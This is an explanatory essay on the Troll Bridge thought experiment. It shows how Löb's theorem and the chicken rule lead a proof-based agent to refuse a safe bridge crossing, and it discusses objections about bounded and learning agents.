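In another thought experiment, similar reasoning about hypothetical proofs stops an agent from doing something safe. *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes an agent that wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll. The troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", which in the simplest version means that the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent gets 10 points for crossing safely, −10 if the bridge blows up and 0 for staying put. It takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. If PA is consistent, as everyone expects, the bridge is safe.

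The agent stays put, because PA proves that crossing would be a disaster:

1. Suppose PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", and suppose the agent crosses anyway.
2. Given how the agent chooses, it can have crossed only because PA also proved that crossing gives 10 or 0.
3. PA has then proved two different payoffs for crossing. It can also verify that the agent crosses, by running the agent's code. So PA is inconsistent.
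4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", then if the agent crosses, it does get −10.
6. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

PA also proves that staying put gives 0, so the agent stays. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents a similar example in abstract form, without the troll.

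The agent's decision not to cross is understandable, because it acts only on proofs and can't prove that PA is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe. But its certainty that the bridge would blow up seems wrong. A commenter thought the reasoning could be sane: if I cross, I must have proved that it was a good idea, so I must have proved my own consistency, so I must be inconsistent. The post's writer replied that a chess player has to work out where a move leads before calling it insane, because a player who starts by assuming that only a lunatic would make the move may avoid it for that reason alone.

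That answer is persuasive, because nothing in the proof bears on whether PA is consistent. Someone who says "if I ever conclude that this atrocity is required, I have gone wrong" has a separate reason to think the atrocity wrong, whereas the agent at the bridge has only the proof that its own trust in proofs makes possible.

The post argues that even an agent that weighs risks won't cross if it thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that it would cross for a dumb reason. At those odds, crossing is worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10, or 9.98 points, so the agent should cross. The post's agent is certain of everything PA proves and normally chooses the action with the higher expected payoff, but it also follows what decision theorists call the chicken rule, which makes it take any action it is certain it won't take. Without this rule, an agent that could prove that it won't cross could also prove "if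 I cross, I will get −1,000", since a conditional with a false first half is true, and it might stay put for that reason alone.

The troll now blows up the bridge if the chicken rule makes the agent cross. Suppose PA proves that crossing gives −10, and the agent crosses. It can't have crossed for the expected payoff, so it must have followed the chicken rule, and the bridge blows up. Löb's theorem then applies as before, and the agent becomes certain that crossing gives −10. The size of the penalty makes no difference. The agent would give up 10 points to avoid losing a millionth of a point, because it regards the loss as certain.

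According to the post, an agent based on logical induction might cross safely many times, apparently learning that the bridge is sound, but it too would eventually find the proof and stop crossing. The post omits the details of this case. One reader objected to extending the argument to agents with limited knowledge of logic. The argument assumes that if PA proves that crossing is bad, the agent expects it to be bad, but a limited agent may not have found the proof yet. Restricting the argument to proofs short enough for the agent to find might repair it, since Critch's theorem covers limits on proof length, but someone would have to check the lengths as carefully as Critch did for FairBot.

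Agents that learn only from rewards, without logical reasoning, don't have this problem. If such an agent starts out optimistic enough to cross, it finds the bridge safe and keeps crossing. But dropping the chicken rule from an agent that reasons logically would let the spurious proofs back in, and according to the post, those are much more common than troll bridges. The post leaves open whether agents need a better theory of what would happen if they acted differently, or whether the problem is too hard for any agent that takes proofs about itself seriously.
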